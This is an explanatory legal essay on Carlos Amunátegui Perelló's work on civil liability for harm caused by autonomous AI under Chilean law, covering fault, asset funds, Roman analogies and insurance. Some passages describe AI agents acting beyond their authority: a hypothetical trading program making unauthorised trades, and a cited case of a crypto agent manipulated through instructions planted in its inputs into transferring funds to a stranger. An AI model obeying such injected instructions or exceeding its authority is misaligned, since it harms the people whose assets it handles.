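# Carlos Amunátegui Perelló on civil liability for harms caused by autonomous AI

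## What does Amunátegui ask about harm done by autonomous systems, and why is it hard for civil law?

Carlos Amunátegui Perelló is a Chilean professor of Roman and civil law who writes about artificial intelligence. Amunátegui (2020) asked, "How do we determine liability for acts of beings without fault or intent?" in *Consciencia, personalidad e Inteligencia Artificial*, a September 2020 column for El Mercurio Legal, the law section of a Santiago newspaper. Civil law ordinarily requires people to compensate others for damage they caused through fault (*culpa*, meaning carelessness) or intent (*dolo*), and he thinks a program is capable of neither.

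In the column, Amunátegui asks about liability for harm done by autonomous systems. He also asks what effect contracts have when a being without a will signs them, and who is responsible when an algorithm discriminates arbitrarily. He calls these the truly relevant questions and has little patience with the worry about conscious machines. He does not answer the liability question, though he suggests that a separate fund of assets might cover the cost.

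### The works that bear on liability

Amunátegui teaches at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. He took his doctorate at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and has published seven monographs, according to the biographical note *Carlos Amunátegui Perelló* from his publisher, Tirant. He has directed a historical commentary on Book IV of the Chilean Civil Code, which covers obligations and contracts and includes the Code's general rules on wrongful damage. He also helped design the reform that added "neurorights", protections for brain activity, to the Chilean Constitution.

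Four of his works are relevant here. The column is a short opinion piece. The book, Amunátegui Perelló's *Arcana Technicae* (2020), is 128 pages on law and artificial intelligence. The publisher dates it April 2020, but other scholars cite it as 2021. In the article *Producciones de agentes artificiales*, Amunátegui Perelló (2021) asked who holds the rights in a picture, a tune or a forecast that an artificial agent produces. "Artificial agent" is his term for a program, with or without a robot body, that performs functions that would require thought from a human. He mentions liability there only in passing.

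The most recent is *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a policy report on Chile's AI bill that Amunátegui published with Matías Aránguiz, a fellow jurist, and Alejandro Jara, of the university's mathematics faculty. It contains the plainest recommendations on liability in any work under Amunátegui's name, chiefly that claimants should have to prove fault. But because all three signed the report, none of its positions can be attributed to him alone.

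The book's second chapter covers legal personality, contracts and tort (liability for harm outside a contract). In *Book Review*, published in the law and technology journal SCRIPTed, Balmaceda Hoyos (2026) calls this chapter the analytical heart of the book and finds its comparisons with Roman law "particularly engaging" as a way to think about liability and ownership. The review is favourable overall, though Balmaceda Hoyos thinks the book's brevity sometimes limits its critical depth. The reviewer also finds that the book pays little attention to rival theories, especially critical algorithm studies and feminist legal theory, or to Latin America beyond Chilean legislation, but considers all these limitations minor.

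The brevity is a bigger drawback for readers interested in liability. The same chapter also covers due process, equality before the law, a Wisconsin case about risk scores in criminal sentencing, and intellectual property, so tort gets little space. The evidence about the tort pages is also second-hand, coming from the review and from scholars who cite the book. The review mentions no rule on who pays. Diez Ringele (2024), in *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley*, cites the book on three points that don't settle who is liable: the history of AI, the obscurity of the concept, and autonomy, meaning that a system can "decide" between two or more possible actions on the basis of its own data.

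### What a claimant has to prove

A person who sues for compensation in a civil-law country such as Chile normally has to show damage, causation and fault. Chilean law recognises actual loss, lost earnings and moral damage, which is harm such as pain or distress that has no market price. Causation is a link between what the defendant did and the damage. Fault means that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. To decide whether the defendant was careless, the judge compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonably careful person in the same position would have foreseen and done.

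Liability that requires all of this is fault-based. Under strict liability, a person pays for damage of a given kind even if they were not careless. The claimant still has to prove damage and causation, and may have to prove something else in place of fault. Under the European proposal on defective products that Diez Ringele describes, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. When everybody behaved reasonably, the victim bears the loss under fault-based liability, while strict liability shifts it to the person the law names.

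Private law has long dealt with harm involving things that cannot be at fault, such as hammers. Diez Ringele quotes the French jurist Georges Ripert for the traditional view that things other than animals have no life, so they can be the instrument of damage but never its cause. A court therefore looks for a person who is responsible. Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, describes this division between persons and things as the basis on which continental private law attributes liability. He argues that agents built on language models, which can carry out tasks on their own, cast doubt on whether the division is sufficient. Amunátegui's question becomes a practical problem when a machine causes harm and the court finds that no person was careless.

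### Why learned behaviour strains fault

Suppose a delivery robot turns onto a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's arm. If an engineer had written a rule that made the robot leave the road whenever something blocked the lane, an expert could find that rule in the program, and the court could ask whether a careful engineer would have included a check for pedestrians. If the robot steers by a neural network, there may be no such rule for the court to examine.

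In the article on ownership, Amunátegui Perelló explains that the programmer of a neural network designs only its configuration. The network then learns its weights, the numbers that set how much each connection counts, from examples. Its ability to do the job well comes from this training and, he writes, is not "programmed".

He makes this point about copyright and does not offer it as a theory of liability. Chilean law protects computer programs as intellectual creations, and he worries that this protection may not cover a model's most valuable abilities, because they come from training. Only trade secrecy seems to him to protect the whole model, and he considers it highly problematic. But the role of training also matters for harm. If nobody wrote the behaviour that broke the pedestrian's arm, the claimant cannot look for the person who wrote it badly. A company that guards its model as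 a trade secret will also be reluctant to show the claimant how it was made.

The parallel with copyright is limited, because copyright depends on who created a work, while negligence depends on who could have prevented the harm by taking care. People chose the robot's training examples, decided how much testing was enough, and put it on the street, and a judge can compare each of those acts with what a careful person would have done. Training moves the search for fault to an earlier stage, and Amunátegui and colleagues accordingly tie liability mainly to the training process.

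Foreseeability is harder to establish. Jaramillo Charles, Micheli Basualto and Zurita Torres point out in *Algunas consecuencias jurídicas de la inteligencia artificial considerada como persona* (2024) that a system designed to learn can behave in ways its own programmer cannot predict. They too raise the point in a different context, an argument that computers can be creative, but they go on to ask who is responsible for damage if a machine becomes wholly autonomous from its creator, programmer and user. Their example is a weapon that destroys a barn it has mistaken for an arms store while a family is sheltering inside. Diez Ringele concludes that in ordinary lawsuits it is difficult to attribute negligence to the people who operate a system that decides for itself, sometimes inexplicably.

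How hard it is to decide whether anyone was at fault depends on how specifically the court describes the event, so calling a learning system's behaviour "unforeseeable" does not settle the question. No engineer could have foreseen that this robot would turn onto this pavement at that moment, but any competent engineer could have foreseen that a robot trained on examples will sometimes misjudge a street unlike those in its training. A court that asks about the exact turn will seldom find carelessness. If it asks about misjudgements in general, it will nearly always find them foreseeable, and must then decide how much testing a careful company owes the public when no amount of testing removes the risk.

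Autonomy is one of several obstacles. Diez Ringele adds opacity, the difficulty of explaining how a system reached its decision; interconnection, which makes it hard to identify everyone who contributed to the damage; and openness, the system's constant need for updates and improvements. In the case of the robot, the company that trained it, the firm that runs it, the supplier of its maps and whoever issued its latest update can each blame the others. Bustos Díaz (2024), in *El principio ético de la intervención humana en la responsabilidad civil*, counts the difficulty of attributing the harmful conduct to a particular person among the subject's greatest complexities. Navarrete Medina, in *La incertidumbre causal en la responsabilidad por actuaciones de la inteligencia artificial*, focuses on the victim's position and argues that the technology's features make it harder to establish the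 elements of liability, particularly fault.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but opacity can also make causation hard to prove. Following the jurist Susana Navas, Diez Ringele distinguishes two meanings of "black box". One is the recorder in which an autonomous machine stores data about its movements and decisions, and the other is the part of its working that nobody can explain. The recorder may show that a robot turned left at a certain second, but not whether a flaw in the model, a dirty camera or a bad map made it turn. Without knowing that, the court may be unable to tell which company caused the injury.

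Chile has no specific regulation for such cases, as Torres Mac-Pherson, Salgado Alonso and Villarroel Contreras observe in *Responsabilidad civil por daños provenientes de ilícitos* (2025), so courts must rely on the general law. Wigg Sotomayor (2024) questions whether present rules can handle systems that teach themselves. Amunátegui is more confident in the older legal materials because of how he thinks lawyers should approach a new object.

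### Cases before definitions

In the column, Amunátegui argues that the law can regulate artificial intelligence without defining it. We cannot define even natural intelligence, but death and humanity are also hard to define, and both have important legal consequences. Legislators tend to define a thing before regulating it. He describes this as an obsession of modern jurists, who suppose that they cannot regulate what they cannot define, and that the undefined thing then falls under some empty rule such as "what is not forbidden is allowed". He cites a Roman maxim from the Digest, the sixth-century collection of jurists' writings, that every definition is dangerous. He adds that definitions are a legacy of Greek philosophy and took a leading place in law only when the early modern world grew insecure about what it could know.

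Amunátegui argues instead that where definitions are uncertain, lawyers should start from cases, work up to rules, concepts and principles, and extend existing legal institutions to the new object. He thinks law need not wait for science or philosophy, because it has a different purpose, which is to construct a just social order. It can therefore act even where philosophy has no answer and science is neutral.

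The article on ownership is a good example of Amunátegui Perelló's method. He asks where a program that paints fits in the nineteenth-century Civil Code, rather than whether it is intelligent or creative. The program is a thing, because the law inherited a division between persons and things, and no one at present treats the program as a person. It is a corporeal thing, because it is not a right and the senses can perceive its output. That output is therefore its "fruit", as a calf was the fruit of a cow for Roman jurists, and fruits belong to the owner of the thing that produced them.

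He does use a functional definition, under which an artificial agent does what would require cognitive acts in a human. This leaves open what intelligence is, so it fits his complaint well enough. A statute needs at least this much definition. Under the Chilean bill, as the government presented it in 2024, a person could sue over damage from the use of an "AI system", so a court would have to decide whether the technology involved was one. Diez Ringele faults the bill's definition for leaving out data but thinks its breadth is prudent because the technology keeps changing. In 2024 Amunátegui told legislators that the bill contained unnecessary definitions, and he and his colleagues repeat this criticism in their report.

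Analogy settles who owns what an autonomous agent produces more easily than who is liable for the harm it does. Whether the agent is compared to a cow, a machine or a Roman slave (Amunátegui himself makes the last comparison), its produce belongs to the owner. For damage, the comparisons lead to different rules. Roman law had a special rule for the master of a slave who did wrong, and modern codes have others for the keepers of animals and for employers. The rule a court extends to the robot may decide who pays and whether the victim must prove carelessness. Someone who reasons from cases therefore has to say which case the robot resembles, and Amunátegui does not do so in the column. The existing institutions he does name there are the company and the inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, and in both of them creditors claim against a fund of assets.

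## Could the system itself pay for the damage?

Under current Chilean law, an AI system cannot pay for damage because it cannot own anything. In the 2021 article on ownership, Amunátegui Perelló writes that everyone considers artificial agents to be things, objects of other people's rights, without any attribute of legal personality. But in the column a few months earlier, he wrote that giving them a status like that of a company or an estate in abeyance (an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted) "no parece descabellado" (does not seem absurd). Financial liability could then fall on a stable patrimony, a body of assets from which creditors can collect.

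The two statements are compatible, because in the article he describes the law in force and in the column a reform that legislators could make. In the article he limits his claim to the time of writing and acknowledges quite a few arguments for giving artificial agents a status of their own, though he does not endorse them there. *Humanize or personify*, an article on "robotic foundations", similarly argues that robots are things today but could in the near future have the legal personality of a foundation, so that there is someone to answer for the damage they cause.

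Amunátegui Perelló classes artificial agents as corporeal things. He regards an agent as a composite of material parts and an algorithm, united by their function, and applies a Roman category that the jurist Pomponius illustrated with a building, a ship and a cupboard. Whether a thing is corporeal affects how owners transfer it and how someone can acquire it through long possession. For liability, it matters more that agents are things at all, because no thing, corporeal or incorporeal, can owe money. A client who sued a trading program would therefore have no defendant.

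### The argument for a separate fund

Amunátegui makes the proposal in a single sentence, but most of the reasoning for it is in the rest of the column. Machines now make decisions, and the law has to settle their legal value. It cannot look for fault or intent in a program, but it can extend existing institutions. Some of these, as his two examples imply, let creditors claim against a body of assets that has no living human owner. The law could set up something similar for an artificial agent, giving victims assets to claim against.

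Amunátegui rules out giving an AI system fundamental rights in the constitutional sense. He writes that an entity usually receives protection equivalent to human rights because it can experience the world and suffer, and an algorithm does not suffer. His example is Tay, a Microsoft program for writing tweets, which the company withdrew within hours in 2016 after it produced messages admiring Hitler and sexually propositioning users. He sees no reason not to silence such a program, although we would have to put up with a human being's outbursts. On this view, a program could have a fund for its creditors and its owner could still switch it off.

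The argument has a gap, because creating a fund doesn't determine when it must pay. If a claimant must prove fault, and a program is incapable of fault, the claimant gets nothing from the program's fund, however large it is. Legislators would have to add a rule, for example that the fund pays whenever the program causes damage, only when it performs worse than a careful human would have, or only when its owner was careless. Amunátegui does not choose between such rules in the column.

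### Companies and unclaimed inheritances

The Chilean Civil Code defines a legal person as a fictitious person that can exercise rights, take on civil obligations and have representatives in and out of court. A company is a legal person and owns its assets itself. The founders put in capital, managers sign contracts in the company's name, and creditors collect from its assets. If the company has limited liability, shareholders can normally lose only what they contributed. The company can go on earning and owing money indefinitely.

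An estate in abeyance is more limited. If no heir has accepted an inheritance within fifteen days of the death, and no executor has charge of the assets, a Chilean court can declare the estate in abeyance and appoint a curator. The curator looks after the property, collects what others owed the deceased and pays the deceased's debts. Creditors bring their claims against the curator. Once an heir accepts, they receive the assets. Jurists have argued over whether the estate is itself a legal person, and most think it is not.

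The estate resembles an artificial agent in that no living owner's will directs it. It also shows that the law can keep a fund separate, and give creditors a human to sue, without creating a new legal person. But the curator's job is to preserve the assets and settle debts, while a trading program takes on new obligations every day. The company is a closer model for such a program, and it better fits Amunátegui's word "stable", since an estate in abeyance is temporary. A foundation may be closer than either, because it consists of assets dedicated to a purpose and has no shareholders.

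### What Roman law did about slaves

Slavery is an obvious comparison for a scholar of Roman law, because Roman masters owned slaves as property, yet slaves made contracts, ran businesses and sometimes did harm. In discussing who owns what artificial agents produce, Amunátegui Perelló writes that their status resembles that of slaves. The Chilean jurist Alejandro Guzmán Brito had said that ideal things, such as intellectual works, bear no natural fruits. Amunátegui Perelló replies that artificial agents do, as Roman slaves did through their labour. He does not extend the comparison to damage in the article or the column, nor does Balmaceda Hoyos name the Roman analogies in the book. This section therefore draws on other scholars for the two institutions that matter most here, the *peculium* and noxal liability.

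The peculium was a fund that a master legally owned but let a slave manage. Deibel (2021) explains in *Back to (for) the Future* that it could include money, houses, fields and even other slaves. Creditors could not sue a slave, and at first they could not sue the master over the slave's contracts either. According to Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, this made outsiders reluctant to do business with slaves. The praetor, the magistrate responsible for litigation, therefore let creditors sue the master for up to the value of the peculium.

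Heine and Quintavalla warn that this cap was only part of the Roman solution. The praetors offered six actions, and in three of them the master's liability had no financial limit. A master who had ordered a particular transaction owed the full amount. So did one who had put a slave in charge of a shop or a ship, as long as the deal fell within the slave's appointment. A reform that copied only the peculium would adopt the cap without these exceptions.

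The peculium covered contracts. For wrongs such as property damage, Roman law had noxal liability, which let the master either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. The master therefore never had to lose more than the slave was worth. The delivery robot that breaks a pedestrian's arm is closer to noxal liability than to the peculium. But handing over software would be a poor remedy, since the owner could surrender one copy and keep running another. Deibel looks to insurance for the modern equivalent, with a ceiling that would probably depend on the technology's market value or the financial benefits it brings.

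The analogy has other limits. Slaves were human beings who could think and suffer, and neither Deibel nor Heine and Quintavalla offer Roman slavery as a blueprint for AI. A slave could also become free, and the victim of a wrong could then sue the former slave directly. Deibel notes that the prospect of freedom gave slaves a reason to work well. A program has no such prospect, so a fund modelled on the peculium has to work entirely through the people around the program.

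### A trading program that loses 100 million pesos

Suppose a program trades with clients' money and has a fund of 40 million pesos. It makes trades the clients never authorised, the clients lose 100 million, and a court holds the fund liable for the whole loss. Who bears the 60 million shortfall depends on the rules the legislature has set for the fund.

| Rule | Fund pays | Owner pays beyond the fund | Clients lose |
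|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The fund is the only source of payment | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| The law required a fund of 70 million | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| The law required a fund of 100 million | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A solvent owner must cover any shortfall | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| A careless owner must cover any shortfall, and this one was careful | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The usual answer to the objection that the fund will be too small is to require minimum capital, but legislators have to set the amount before anyone knows how large the loss will be. A fund of 100 million covers this loss, but if clients lost 300 million, they would be 200 million short. Earlier claims also reduce the fund. If the program's original fund had already paid out 25 million, only 15 million would remain for these clients, unless the law required the owner to top it up.

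Recourse to the owner works better for the clients if the owner can pay. They would collect from the fund first, but it would no longer limit liability. The fund would still be useful if the owner went bankrupt, provided the owner's other creditors could not claim it. If the owner had only 20 million in other assets, the clients would recover 60 million and lose 40 million.

The Roman actions that Heine and Quintavalla describe would allow intermediate results. One made the master liable for whatever he gained from the slave's transaction. If the owner gained 25 million from the program's trades, a similar rule would add that sum to the 40 million in the fund and leave the clients with a loss of 35 million.

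Another problem was the master's own claim on the peculium. Suppose the program's fund owes its owner 10 million. Under the ordinary Roman rule, the master deducted such a debt first, which would leave the clients 30 million. But a master who knew about the slave's trading could have to share proportionally with the other creditors. With claims then totaling 110 million, the clients would receive about 36.4 million. A legislature that created a fund for an artificial agent would also need to decide whether the owner is paid first, since owners will often be among the fund's creditors.

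### Could owners hide behind the fund?

A capped fund may also let the people who profit from a system shift its losses to others. Ramos-Zaga gives the most developed answer in a 2026 article in Revista Jurídica Austral, where he draws on the peculium to propose a segregated pool of assets for AI agents. He does not cite Amunátegui. He is concerned with agents that can act on real assets and that outsiders can manipulate by slipping instructions into the material the agents read. He cites an agent built to handle cryptocurrency that transferred more than 400,000 dollars to a stranger who asked for it on a social network.

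The firm that deploys the agent would have to pay into the pool, and liability insurance would supplement it. The contribution would depend on how much the agent can do, for instance whether it has access to bank accounts, and on how much it deals with third parties. A customer-service chatbot that works under direct human supervision and cannot act on other systems would need no pool. A human representative would manage the money and handle claims. The agent would have no personality rights or standing to sue.

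The pool would cover only economic losses from the agent's assigned work, such as unauthorised transfers or the destruction of digital assets. Ramos-Zaga leaves moral damage and harm to fundamental rights to the general law. Even if the pool extended to physical accidents, the pedestrian with the broken arm would have to seek compensation for pain under the general law.

Ramos-Zaga responds to the charge that owners could use the agent as a shield. When the pool and the insurance run out, he says, the developer of the model and the firm that deployed it could owe the rest, in proportion to their part in causing the damage. The developer would be liable if it documented the model's limitations badly, or if the model was easier to manipulate than one could reasonably expect given the state of the art. The deploying firm would be liable if it gave the agent power over assets without the safeguards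 documented as available. He adds that the contribution and the insurance premium make the firm bear part of the risk in advance.

The answer is only partly convincing, because the scheme does not guarantee full compensation when nobody was careless. In the trading example, suppose that the pool and the insurance total 40 million pesos, that the developer documented the model properly and that the firm installed every available safeguard. The scheme guarantees the clients the 40 million, but under Ramos-Zaga's conditions neither the developer nor the firm owes the remaining 60 million. The clients bear that loss unless some other rule makes someone liable, which is possible because he would leave existing law in force.

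The cap also weakens deterrence. A program has no interest of its own in keeping money, so the fund can deter only the people who pay into it, and the cap limits how much they can lose. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of the 100 million loss, and a safeguard costing 5 million would remove that risk. The safeguard is worth buying, since it prevents an expected loss of 10 million, and an owner who had to cover the whole loss would buy it. But an owner who can lose only the 40 million in the fund faces an expected loss of 4 million, and saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

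### Electronic persons in Europe

The best-known official text on the subject is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of possible solutions, most of them forms of insurance or compensation fund. The last was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. For the time being, the Parliament said, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Amunátegui Perelló describes the resolution as recommending a status for artificial agents as a way to establish their liability. Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera (2024), who teach at Chilean universities, likewise count the creation of electronic personality among its recommendations. The resolution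 is more cautious than these descriptions suggest, because it only asked the Commission to consider such a status.

One of the Parliament's options was a public register in which anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits of its liability for property damage. A client could consult it before trusting a program with money, much as a Roman merchant might ask about a slave's peculium, but it would not help a pedestrian who never chose to deal with the robot. The Parliament also said that, except for damage to property, the law should not restrict compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. Making a capped fund the only source of payment for a broken arm would go against that principle.

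European institutions soon turned against electronic personality. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability concluded that it was unnecessary. In the group's view, even the harm that fully autonomous systems cause generally comes from risks attributable to existing people or companies, and where it does not, new laws directed at individuals are better than a new kind of person. An electronic person would also need assets to pay claims. The group thought this would in effect cap liability, and that claimants would then try to get round the cap by suing the people behind the machine, as happens with companies. In October 2020, several weeks after Amunátegui's column, the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Chilean scholars still discuss the idea. Gonzalez (2026), in *Personalidad electronica como mecanismo de atribucion de responsabilidad*, considers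 it as a way to assign liability.

A separate patrimony does not require a new legal person, so the expert group's objection weakens Amunátegui's suggestion less than it may seem to. He mentions the estate in abeyance as well as the company, and Ramos-Zaga designs a fund for an agent without full legal personality. But the group's point about existing persons also applies to a fund. An owner can already form a company with 40 million pesos in capital and have it own and run the trading program. Clients who deal with that company can normally collect only from its assets, much as they would from the program's own fund. A new status would improve their position only if the law required owners to put in enough money, or to pay when it ran out.

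## If a person must pay, who should it be, and must fault be proved?

If an artificial agent is a thing and owns nothing, its victims need a person to sue. In *Arcana Technicae*, Amunátegui writes that the traditional concepts are not entirely suitable for making the *titulares* of artificial agents (the people who hold rights over them) liable when their agents harm third parties. Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues quote this passage and agree with it. Amunátegui also argues that a fault-based model faces several objections and would make liability extremely rare or merely residual.

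In those sentences he names no replacement for fault and does not mention makers, mere users or insurance. Strict liability would resolve his objection, but so might a presumption of fault or the separate fund he suggested in his column. The passage is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 report he signed with Aránguiz and Jara, which would require claimants to prove fault. Whether liability would be so rare depends on what Chilean courts can do with existing rules.

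### The delivery robot under Chilean law

In the earlier example, a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's arm. Suppose a delivery firm leases the robot from its maker, and the injury costs the pedestrian 12 million pesos in medical bills and lost wages. The table shows what would happen if a court applied each rule to the accident, directly or by analogy.

| Rule | Who would pay | What the pedestrian must prove | How the defendant can escape |
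|---|---|---|---|
| Own fault (Civil Code, arts. 2314 and 2329) | Whoever was careless: the maker, the firm or both | Damage, causation and carelessness, unless the court presumes it | By showing due care, if the court presumed fault |
| People in one's charge (arts. 2320 and 2322) | The delivery firm | Damage caused by the wrongful act of someone working for the firm | By showing that it could not have prevented the act |
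| Animals (art. 2326) | The owner or the person using the animal | That the animal caused the damage | By showing that neither it nor its employee was at fault |
| Fierce animals (art. 2327) | Whoever keeps the animal | That the animal caused the damage | Proof of care is no defence |
| Falling objects (art. 2328) | Everyone living in that part of the building, in shares | That the object came from there | By showing that one particular person was to blame |
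| Consumer law (art. 23) | The seller or service provider | Being a consumer, and harm from negligence in a sale or service | By showing due care, if the court presumed negligence |

The general rule applies without analogy. Article 2314 obliges anyone who commits an intentional or negligent wrong to compensate the victim. Article 2329 repeats the principle and gives three examples: firing a gun recklessly, lifting the slabs off a ditch or pipe in the street without protecting passers-by, and leaving an aqueduct or bridge across a road in a dangerous state. The jurist Arturo Alessandri read Article 2329 as a presumption of fault for accidents that, by their nature or circumstances, can be put down to carelessness. A robot leaving its route and hitting someone on the pavement looks like such an accident.

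The presumption helps the pedestrian a lot if something broke. Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues follow the jurist Enrique Barros, who thinks that once a victim proves the damage and a defect, the judge can in principle presume that the defect caused the damage and that the maker was at fault. Courts have also tended not to require victims to identify the careless employee. In a case about a child's cochlear implants, the Santiago Court of Appeals presumed fault because the implants, made by a specialist company, had stopped working. But the defendant must have had control over the thing or activity, so a maker may not be liable if someone else installed a faulty update.

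The presumption of fault is weaker when nothing malfunctioned. Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues distinguish "simple" damage, as when a car's sensors fail, from "complex" damage, which results from a system's learning or autonomy. They imagine a self-driving car that, after five years on the road, mistakes a building's shadow for an obstacle, swerves into a tree and kills its passenger. They point out that Article 2329 only presumes fault, so it does not help if there was none.

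One reply is that putting an unpredictable machine on the street is itself careless. Wigg Sotomayor (2024), in *Panorama del fenómeno de la inteligencia artificial*, finds this hard to maintain when the machine is legally on sale. She also describes more specific kinds of fault, in manufacture, maintenance and coding. Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues give the example of a hacked surveillance drone that hits a pedestrian a few days after a security patch became available. If the delivery firm had ignored such a patch, it could hardly defend itself by saying that learning machines are unpredictable. Amunátegui's "extremely rare" therefore seems too strong for failed sensors and missed updates, though it fits a well-made, well-maintained robot that misjudges a shadow.

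### Is the robot more like a servant or a mule?

Article 2320 makes people responsible for those in their care, including businesses for their employees. Article 2322 makes masters answer for servants who do wrong while performing their duties. If a remote supervisor on the firm's payroll was careless, these rules apply without any extension. Lawyers would like to extend them to the robot because, as Wigg Sotomayor notes, Chilean courts have made it hard for businesses to escape liability by proving their own diligence.

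The Code requires both the employee and the employer to be at fault, but Wigg Sotomayor thinks a robot cannot be at fault because it has no will or judgement. Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues see a possible solution. Fault in Chilean civil law is judged by a standard of conduct, not a state of mind, so a court could compare the robot's driving with that of a careful person and hold the firm liable if the robot did worse. Similarly, a 2025 Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable but excuse them if the system met the standard of care that applies to humans doing the same job.

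A human standard gives companies no reason to make a robot safer than a person, and some tasks may have no human equivalent. It also leaves the employer's excuse in place. Under article 2322, a master owes nothing if the servant did the job improperly in a way that the master could not have foreseen or prevented with ordinary care. All the liability then falls on the servant, so if the servant is a robot, the pedestrian gets nothing.

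The rules on animals avoid the problem of the robot's fault, because animals are not expected to be careful. They also suit the lease, since under article 2326 a person who uses someone else's animal is liable in the same way as its owner. The user can then claim against the owner if the damage came from a defect that the owner should have known about and did not disclose. By analogy, the delivery firm would compensate the pedestrian and could then claim against the maker if such a defect caused the harm.

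Wigg Sotomayor objects that animals act on instinct, while a robot's behaviour comes from code and data and is, at least in theory, easier to control. That seems a better reason for making the maker share the cost than for rejecting the comparison with animals. A more serious limitation is that article 2326 excuses a careful owner, so the pedestrian still goes uncompensated if nobody was at fault. Only article 2327 rules out that excuse, but it covers fierce animals that are of no use for guarding or working a property, and a delivery robot has little in common with those.

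Article 2328 is the weakest analogy because it concerns things that come from the upper part of a building. Wigg Sotomayor considers it unsuitable unless the robot throws something or falls from a height. Its way of sharing the loss is still interesting, because it helps a victim who cannot tell which of several people was responsible. If the maker, the delivery firm, the map supplier and the company behind the latest update shared the 12 million pesos equally, each would owe 3 million. But three of them might have had nothing to do with the accident, and a court would need a better reason to make them pay than their work on the robot.

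### Can the pedestrian use consumer law?

Article 23 of Chile's consumer protection law applies when a supplier's negligence in a sale or service harms a consumer, for example because a product is unsafe. Chilean courts and scholars have extended the idea of a consumer to people who use something another person bought, and to people hurt before they could buy. A passer-by belongs to neither group. If the robot had hit the customer waiting for the parcel instead, that customer would have a much better claim against the delivery firm.

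Scholars disagree about whether article 23 applies to the maker. Hernán Corral would limit it to the seller, while Francisca Barrientos would include the maker because the contracts along the supply chain are connected. Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues side with Barros, who thinks sellers are liable under article 23 for breaching their own safety duties and makers are liable under the Civil Code. On Barros's view, the pedestrian would again rely on article 2329 and the presumption of fault.

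Chile does have strict liability for one class of products: medical products. Under its Health Code, someone injured by a defective one must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove carelessness. The defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that the danger could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A patient injured by a defective medical robot may therefore have an easier case than a pedestrian injured by a defective delivery robot, even if the same software flaw caused both accidents.

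### Should the person who takes the gains bear the losses?

Amunátegui Perelló's view that an agent's fruits belong to its owner suggests another way to choose who pays. He bases this view on article 643 of the Civil Code and applies it to services and predictions as well as physical goods. He writes that a financial forecast is the agent's natural fruit and the price someone pays for it is a civil fruit. If the owner has leased out the agent, the lessee takes the fruits, as does a usufructuary, who has a right to use another person's property and keep what it yields. The delivery firm that leases the robot would therefore own what the robot earns.

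One could infer from Amunátegui Perelló's reasoning that the owner or lessee of an AI agent should pay for the damage it causes, though he does not say so in the article. The law gives them everything the agent produces even if they did nothing to earn it, and it could equally make them pay for the harm even if they were not careless. Wigg Sotomayor reports a similar argument from scholars who think that an owner who benefits from a robot should also accept its risks.

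However, the Code does not always make the person who owns the gains strictly liable for the losses. A cow's owner also owns its calves, but under article 2326 owes nothing for damage the cow does if neither the owner nor the person in charge of it was at fault. Anyone who relies on Amunátegui's analogy with fruits therefore needs a further argument for why owning the gains should bring strict liability for the losses.

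It is also unclear who takes the gains. The delivery firm collects fees and the maker collects rent. Amunátegui Perelló adds that where copyright protects an agent, what the agent produces belongs to the copyright holder, who may be the maker. The parties can settle much of this by contract, so if liability simply followed the right to the fruits, a delivery company could lease its robots to a subsidiary with no assets and leave the pedestrian to sue the subsidiary. The benefit from a robot is a good reason to charge the businesses behind it rather than a passer-by, but it is a poor guide to how those businesses should divide the bill.

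### Liability for whoever controls the risk

Control may be a better guide. The maker chooses the design and training data and often supplies the updates. The operator, here the delivery firm, decides where the robot goes and who supervises it. A private user can usually do little more than follow the instructions. Quesada Páez (2026) bases a scheme for Spanish and European law on these differences in *La atribución de responsabilidad civil por actos de sistemas autónomos*, but she also considers who benefits and who can insure.

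If the robot hit the pedestrian because of a safety defect, European product liability law would make its maker pay without proof of carelessness. If the firm sent the robot down a street that the maker had said was unsuitable for it, the firm would pay for breaching a duty. Quesada Páez calls this "normative fault". The court asks whether a professional user met duties set in advance, such as following the instructions, supervising the system and keeping records, rather than what the user could have foreseen. A private user would pay only for plainly abnormal use or gross carelessness.

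She would also make the evidence easier to obtain. The pedestrian would have to show the damage and its link to the risk the robot created, and the defendant would then have to prove an excuse. Missing records would count against the company that should have kept them.

Quesada Páez is less clear about the accident that worries Amunátegui, in which the robot had no defect and everyone followed the rules. In one place she would make the owner or possessor strictly liable as a last resort, by analogy with the Spanish rule on animals. Elsewhere she limits strict liability to defective products and bases all other liability on breach of duty. The analogy would not work as well in Chile, because the Spanish rule excuses a keeper only for *force majeure* (an overwhelming outside event) or the victim's own fault, while article 2326 excuses any keeper who was not at fault.

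The liable company pays compensation from its own money or from insurance. Quesada Páez proposes compulsory insurance in her introduction but not in her conclusions, so a pedestrian could win a claim and still collect nothing from a bankrupt firm. The scheme gives companies a strong reason to take care, since each pays for the risks it can reduce. That incentive weakens once a delivery firm has met every duty on the list, because doing more saves it nothing in compensation unless the last-resort rule applies.

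### Insurance and compensation funds

Some scholars would compensate victims in these cases without holding anyone liable. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that medical AI strengthens the case for compensating patients without proof of fault, because negligence law is difficult to apply to such systems. Emiliano Marchisio (2021) makes a similar argument about AI in general. He thinks that algorithms can err without any flaw in their design, and that making producers and programmers pay in such cases may discourage useful technology. He would use a no-fault scheme only where producers and programmers complied with scientifically validated standards and there is no evidence of negligence.

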